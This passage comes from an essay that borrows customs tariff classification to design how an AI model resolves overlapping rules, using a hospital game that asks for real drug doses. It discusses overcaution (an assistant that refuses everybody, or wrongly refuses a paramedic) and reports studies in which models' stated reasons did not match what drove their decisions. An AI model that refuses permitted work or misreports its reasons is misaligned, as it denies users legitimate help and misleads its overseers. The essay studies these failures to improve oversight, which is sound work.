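Researchers could find out whether the order of the tests itself helps by giving one model the same requests with the tests in the intended order, in a shuffled order and all at once. They could then compare its decisions with those of the people who wrote the rules. The tariff benchmarks don't settle this, because the system with fixed steps and the agent that planned its own steps used different models.

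### Specificity

Once it has several candidate rules, the assistant would check whether one falls within another and, if so, apply the narrower one. If the company had a rule on dose calculators within a wider rule on medical software, the assistant should apply the dose calculator rule, for the same reason that electric shavers are classified under their own heading rather than a broader one. The categories in the game example only overlap, since most games don't involve medicine and most medical questions don't involve games. The assistant should therefore go on to the next test without ranking them.

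Overseers can mark which rules they wrote as exceptions to others. Otherwise, a rule may look specific only because the developer wrote a lot about that subject. A developer with forty detailed rules on fiction and two on medicine would nearly always have a narrow fiction rule that fits. To check for this, overseers can split a rule into several narrower ones that together mean the same thing. If the assistant's decisions change, those decisions depend on how finely the developer divided its rules.

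### Essential character

The assistant can apply the removal test by rewriting the request. Without the story, the program would still calculate doses that someone could give to a real patient. If invented drugs replaced the real ones, it would still be a hospital game, and most players probably wouldn't mind. The request's essential character could be the story or the real doses, depending on whether one asks what the user would enjoy or what could hurt somebody, much as the result in *Sportex* depended on choosing flexibility.

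The overseers therefore have to specify the property in advance. For the medical rules, it might be whether any part of the output could injure someone who used it outside the game. To check that the assistant relies on this property, they could request the game with invented drugs, then the game with real drugs but no doses, then the dose calculator without a game. The assistant's response should depend only on whether the request involves real doses.

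The assistant can also apply different rules to different parts of a request, whereas a customs officer must put a whole shower curtain set, hooks included, under one heading. The assistant can write the plot under the fiction rules, write the code under the software rules, and handle the doses under the medical rules. This avoids most of the argument about essential character and leaves only the decision whether to put real or invented doses in the game.

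### Limits on which features count

The user may add that the game is only for fun, which the assistant can't check. It can check what the program does by running it with a real drug and a body weight of 70 kg and seeing whether it gives a usable dose. Ford had to pay for its seats, but a user can easily say that a game is for fun, so an assistant that relaxed its medical rules for every story would soon receive many more of them.

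Purpose can still matter. A nursing school might want this game, with real doses, to teach its students. The overseers could decide which evidence of purpose counts, such as an account that the company has verified as belonging to a school. This works only as long as faking the evidence takes more effort than it is worth to the faker. The company could test the rule by paying people to try to obtain real dose calculations with any wording they like. It should also count how many honest requests from nursing schools the assistant turns down, because an assistant that refuses everybody would pass the first test.

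### Published rulings with reasons

After deciding, the assistant would write a short ruling that records the request, the rules that fitted, the deciding feature and a change that would have reversed the result. For the game, it might record that the company supplied invented doses because the calculator would work outside the game, and that a verified nursing school would have had real ones. Overseers would review the rulings, remove personal details and publish the rulings that might help with later requests. An assistant handles too many requests for overseers to publish every ruling, so the best candidates are rulings on requests that went beyond the first step.

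The reviewers would need to check whether the result is right and whether the cited rule supports it. A ruling that cites the wrong rule would mislead anyone who relied on it for the next case. Zhang and colleagues mention an evaluation in which two commercial legal research tools hallucinated on about 17% and 33% of queries, although both could look up their sources.

Published reasons are useful only if they help people predict later decisions. Overseers could show readers the ruling on the hospital game, describe a similar game about a veterinary clinic, and ask them to predict what the assistant will do. If they predict no better than people who haven't seen the ruling, publishing it has achieved very little.

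### Separate amendment

If requests for medical games keep reaching the last step, the company may want new rules for teaching simulations. Until it adopts them, the assistant should apply the existing rules, even if it could guess the new ones. The company can revise its rules in days, so it doesn't need the five-year cycle of the HS, but it still needs interim answers that people can accept.

Amendments are harder to keep separate from ordinary decisions when a category is learned than when it is written. Franklin and colleagues consider retraining on new data during use essential for extending concepts to new conditions. But if the new data include the assistant's own recent decisions, lenient answers become examples for later ones, and the category can drift without anyone deciding to change it. Overseers would therefore have to approve the training examples as well as the written rules.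 After each revision, they could rerun a fixed set of old requests and check that decisions changed only where intended.

### When one mistake is much worse than the other

The last tie-break in customs law is to pick the candidate heading with the highest number. If the assistant did the same, it would follow whichever set of rules the company happened to list last. If those were the rules for software help, the user would get a working calculator with real doses.

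An arbitrary choice is tolerable for duties because an importer can claim back an overpayment and customs can collect a shortfall. Mistakes can hold up shipments or lead to penalties, but they mostly cost money, and roughly the same amount whether the duty was too high or too low. The comparison fails when a mistake causes harm that a later payment can't reverse, such as an overdose.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that releasing the real doses would be a mistake. Suppose that a mistaken release carries a loss of 100, that withholding the doses from someone who could safely have had them carries a loss of 1, and that referring the request to a pharmacist, who always decides correctly, carries a loss of 0.5. The expected losses are then $100p$ for releasing, $1-p$ for withholding and 0.5 for referring.

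| Probability that release is a mistake | Release | Withhold | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | Release |
| 5% | 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 80% | 80 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Withhold |

Without a pharmacist, the assistant should release the doses only if $100p < 1-p$, which means that $p$ must be below about 1%. More generally, if a wrong action costs $\lambda$ times as much as needless caution, a system should act only when its confidence $c$ that the action is right satisfies

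$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With equal losses, $\lambda = 1$ and the threshold is 50%. At exactly 50%, both choices have the same expected loss, so a heading number is as good a way to choose as any. With $\lambda = 100$, the threshold is 99%, and a tie at 50% falls far below it.

The last step for the game should therefore be caution or referral, but caution doesn't always mean refusing. If a paramedic asks how to treat an overdose, wrongly refusing may do more harm than wrongly answering, and the overseers would have to treat refusal as the worse mistake. They have to decide this by judging the likely harm, not by following the order of a list.

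Referral makes reviewers spend much of their time on answers that were already right. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested a method that makes models question their own answers. Across eleven models, the method withheld answers to an average of 12.3% of questions and reduced the hallucination rate by an average of about a third. But the models would have got only 31.3% of the withheld questions wrong. At that rate, referral is worthwhile if preventing one mistake is worth more than about 3.2 reviews.

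A system can also refer only the doubtful part of a decision to an expert. Kim and colleagues kept the digits of each predicted tariff code only up to the point where the model's confidence dropped. One shipment's description mentioned frozen neckbones but no species. The model gave the meat chapter a probability near 1, but gave only 0.38 to a digit that determines the heading, so an expert could take over at that digit.

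Kim and colleagues counted a gain when shortening a code removed a wrong ending and a loss when it removed a right one. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, they shortened 21.8% of the codes, for 508 gains and 360 losses. A threshold of 0.9 shortened about half, for 869 gains and 1,413 losses. The lower threshold is better if gains and losses count equally, but the higher one is better if a wrong ending is ten times as bad as a missing right one. Another language model supplied the reference codes, so these figures measure agreement with that model. For the game, the equivalent would be building the hospital, the patients and the scoring, and referring only the table of doses.

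### Knowing when to start

Every shipment that reaches a port needs a code, so nobody has to decide whether to classify it. An AI assistant, by contrast, answers most requests without a special procedure. Unless the company spends the time and money to run the full sequence on every request, something has to detect the unusual ones.

Many proposed detectors start from a classifier trained on familiar categories and treat an input as unfamiliar if the classifier is uncertain or its internal features are unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can't work reliably. A classifier that has learned only what separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them. It may also be uncertain about an ambiguous picture of a cat, even though cats are familiar. In one test, they trained a classifier on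 airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to learn how a dog differs from a cat, and a detector based on its features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar pictures, when guessing would score 0.5.

Hybrid requests are probably among the hardest to detect. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports that out-of-scope requests are much harder to recognize when they share the style of in-scope ones. The request for the hospital game looks like any other game request until the user mentions real doses.

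Language models learn from far broader data than a classifier of cats and dogs, so they may have more information to work with. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested six open models and found that a simple probe of a model's internal activity could indicate whether a question was answerable, though the signal transferred only partly to other subjects. A gate built on such a signal still identified underspecified turns in conversations with far higher precision than chance.

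A model may identify a problem and continue reasoning anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on questions with missing information, such as school arithmetic problems with one quantity removed. The reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, were worse at recognizing unanswerable questions than both people and versions of the same models without the reasoning training. Yet they usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Rewarding several small models for stopping at that point improved abstention performance by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter.

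Models handle ambiguous requests worse than impossible ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six frontier models that accept images on 6,069 instructions for robots. The models declined 41.3% of the instructions that mentioned an absent object, but only 2.6% of those that could have meant more than one object. More reasoning effort made models in the GPT 5.4 family less likely to decline. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that underspecified questions were the hardest kind for every model tested, and that models tend to commit to one plausible interpretation even when told to ask. The hospital game is an ambiguous case, because nothing about it is impossible.

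Results from newer models show that frequent wrong answers aren't inevitable, at least on questions of fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but it was worse than either Gemini model at declining to answer when it didn't know. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46, so it was wrong on about 22 of the other 32 questions in every hundred. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a wrong-answer rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of questions right and only 5% wrong.

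### Do models weigh the cost of being wrong?

Even a model that can abstain may not do so more often when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. They told the models how many points a wrong answer would lose, and varied this penalty from 0.1 to 100. The size of the penalty made almost no difference to how often the models abstained.

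The researchers then applied the threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this improved all ten models' scores at high penalties. The scores were still below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The rule was sound, but the models' stated confidence was much too high.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) distinguishes how often models abstain from whether they adjust to a confidence threshold. Moon told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right met a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line present, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also describes a test of four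 frontier models that abstained more as the threshold rose, but scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than a model that always abstained would have.

An overseer shouldn't assume that an assistant that refers many cases is referring the right ones. The company could set the threshold from outside the assistant, but would have to recalibrate it for each kind of question. When Moon set an external threshold using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the threshold did worse at 75% than the simple abstention line.

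*GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deferral, which the application imposes afterwards, from abstention that a model learns in training, and notes that a system can use both. It also defines two measures suitable for testing either. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, and selective risk is the share of those cases it gets wrong. The assistant's overseers should report both figures separately for familiar requests, plainly strange ones and hybrids, because a single average could hide a failure on the hybrids.

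Training can help too, but the obvious reward is fragile. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, rewarded a maze-running agent with 1 for reaching the goal, a smaller amount for retreating to a safe square and 0 for an error. With a reward of 0.3 or more for retreating, the agent soon retreated every time. Once it had almost stopped trying for the goal, standard training gave it very little push to start again. They replaced the average reward with

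$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success, $p_E$ is the probability of an error and $c$ sets the degree of caution. The logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so an agent that always retreats gets a strong push back towards the goal.

On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting of a language model trained this way reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model had trained only on mathematics, but more cautious instructions also raised its $F_1$ score for abstaining on unanswerable questions about history, medicine and other subjects from 0.472 to 0.677. This is encouraging evidence that caution can carry over to new subjects. Arora and colleagues did not test agents on coding or other long tasks, where retreating safely may itself be difficult.

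### Objections to the comparison

Unlike a tariff heading, a learned category has no written text that a judge could reread. Good training results don't show exactly which category the system has learned, and Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn in *You Are What You Eat* that training may sometimes favour a simpler solution that fits the data slightly worse.

The assistant's written rules don't remove the problem. An ordered procedure can determine which rules to compare, but it can't ensure that the assistant recognizes "two pinches for every stone the patient weighs" as a dose. Unlike judges, overseers can try thousands of such variants on a copy of the assistant before anyone relies on it. These tests will find some of the category's borders, but the objection still holds for the rest.

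The assistant's rulings may also give reasons that had little to do with its decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3 and two Claude models on deployment decisions in which they could look at safety evidence first. In close decisions, the test's framing of the evidence could strongly affect whether a model looked at it, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the framing. They often cited probability, which had little effect.

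One could answer that judges have hidden motives too, and that their published reasons still constrain the next case because lawyers quote them. For an assistant, somebody has to supply that constraint. The company could give a second system the rules and the stated reasons but not the decision, and hold back any answer that the second system didn't also reach. Overseers could also change the feature cited in the ruling to see whether the decision changes, then do the same with a feature the ruling never mentioned, such as the user's tone. These checks would make poor explanations detectable, though they would not reveal what caused the decision.

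Customs disputes have opposing parties with money at stake, which is harder to reproduce. An importer who overpays will look for the flaw in a ruling, and the government will defend its revenue. A user will complain if the assistant wrongly refuses the game but be pleased if it wrongly supplies the doses, and the person who might be hurt isn't in the conversation. If only users could appeal, they would therefore complain mostly about excessive caution, which could gradually make the rules more lenient. The company could appoint an opponent, a person or another AI system, and reward it for finding decisions that were too permissive. This would partly correct the imbalance, but an appointed opponent has less reason to persist than a carmaker facing a 25% duty.

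Values also differ from lists of products. Once a court has classified a fishing cable as steel, the polypropylene in it no longer matters under the tariff. But when the assistant withholds real doses, the user's wish for a realistic game still matters, and a good answer would satisfy as much of it as possible. Caputo quotes H. L. A. Hart's view that courts must balance competing interests where rules and precedents don't settle a case, and sorting a request into a category doesn't balance those interests.

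The assistant may not even know what the user values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery inside a closed courtyard to a fast food restaurant outside it. The only way into the courtyard is through an unlocked building, but Alice doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who overlooks her lack of knowledge will conclude that she prefers fast food. In simulated mazes with the same structure, an algorithm that didn't account for what the walker understood made this mistake with high confidence. An algorithm that inferred the walker's understanding and preferences together got the preferences right, and its conclusions were closer to those of 100 human participants.

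Similarly, someone who asks an AI system for real drug doses may want only realism, and may not have considered that invented drugs with realistic side effects could provide it. The best step might be for the system to ask what the person wants. A customs officer can ask about the goods but has little reason to ask what the importer hopes to achieve. Customs procedures are therefore better suited to deciding which rules apply than to weighing the interests behind those rules.

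The last objection is that consistency can entrench a mistake. American law has kept a doubtful definition of "diary" since 2002, and an assistant could repeat a bad ruling in millions of conversations within a week. The company could correct the ruling everywhere at once, which no court can do, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. Checking whether models agree won't necessarily reveal it, as the tariff tests showed. One safeguard is to let rulings expire, as European binding rulings do after three years. Another is to give a random sample of settled cases to people who haven't seen the earlier decisions. Both would make rulings somewhat less consistent, because a fresh reviewer will sometimes overturn one that was right.
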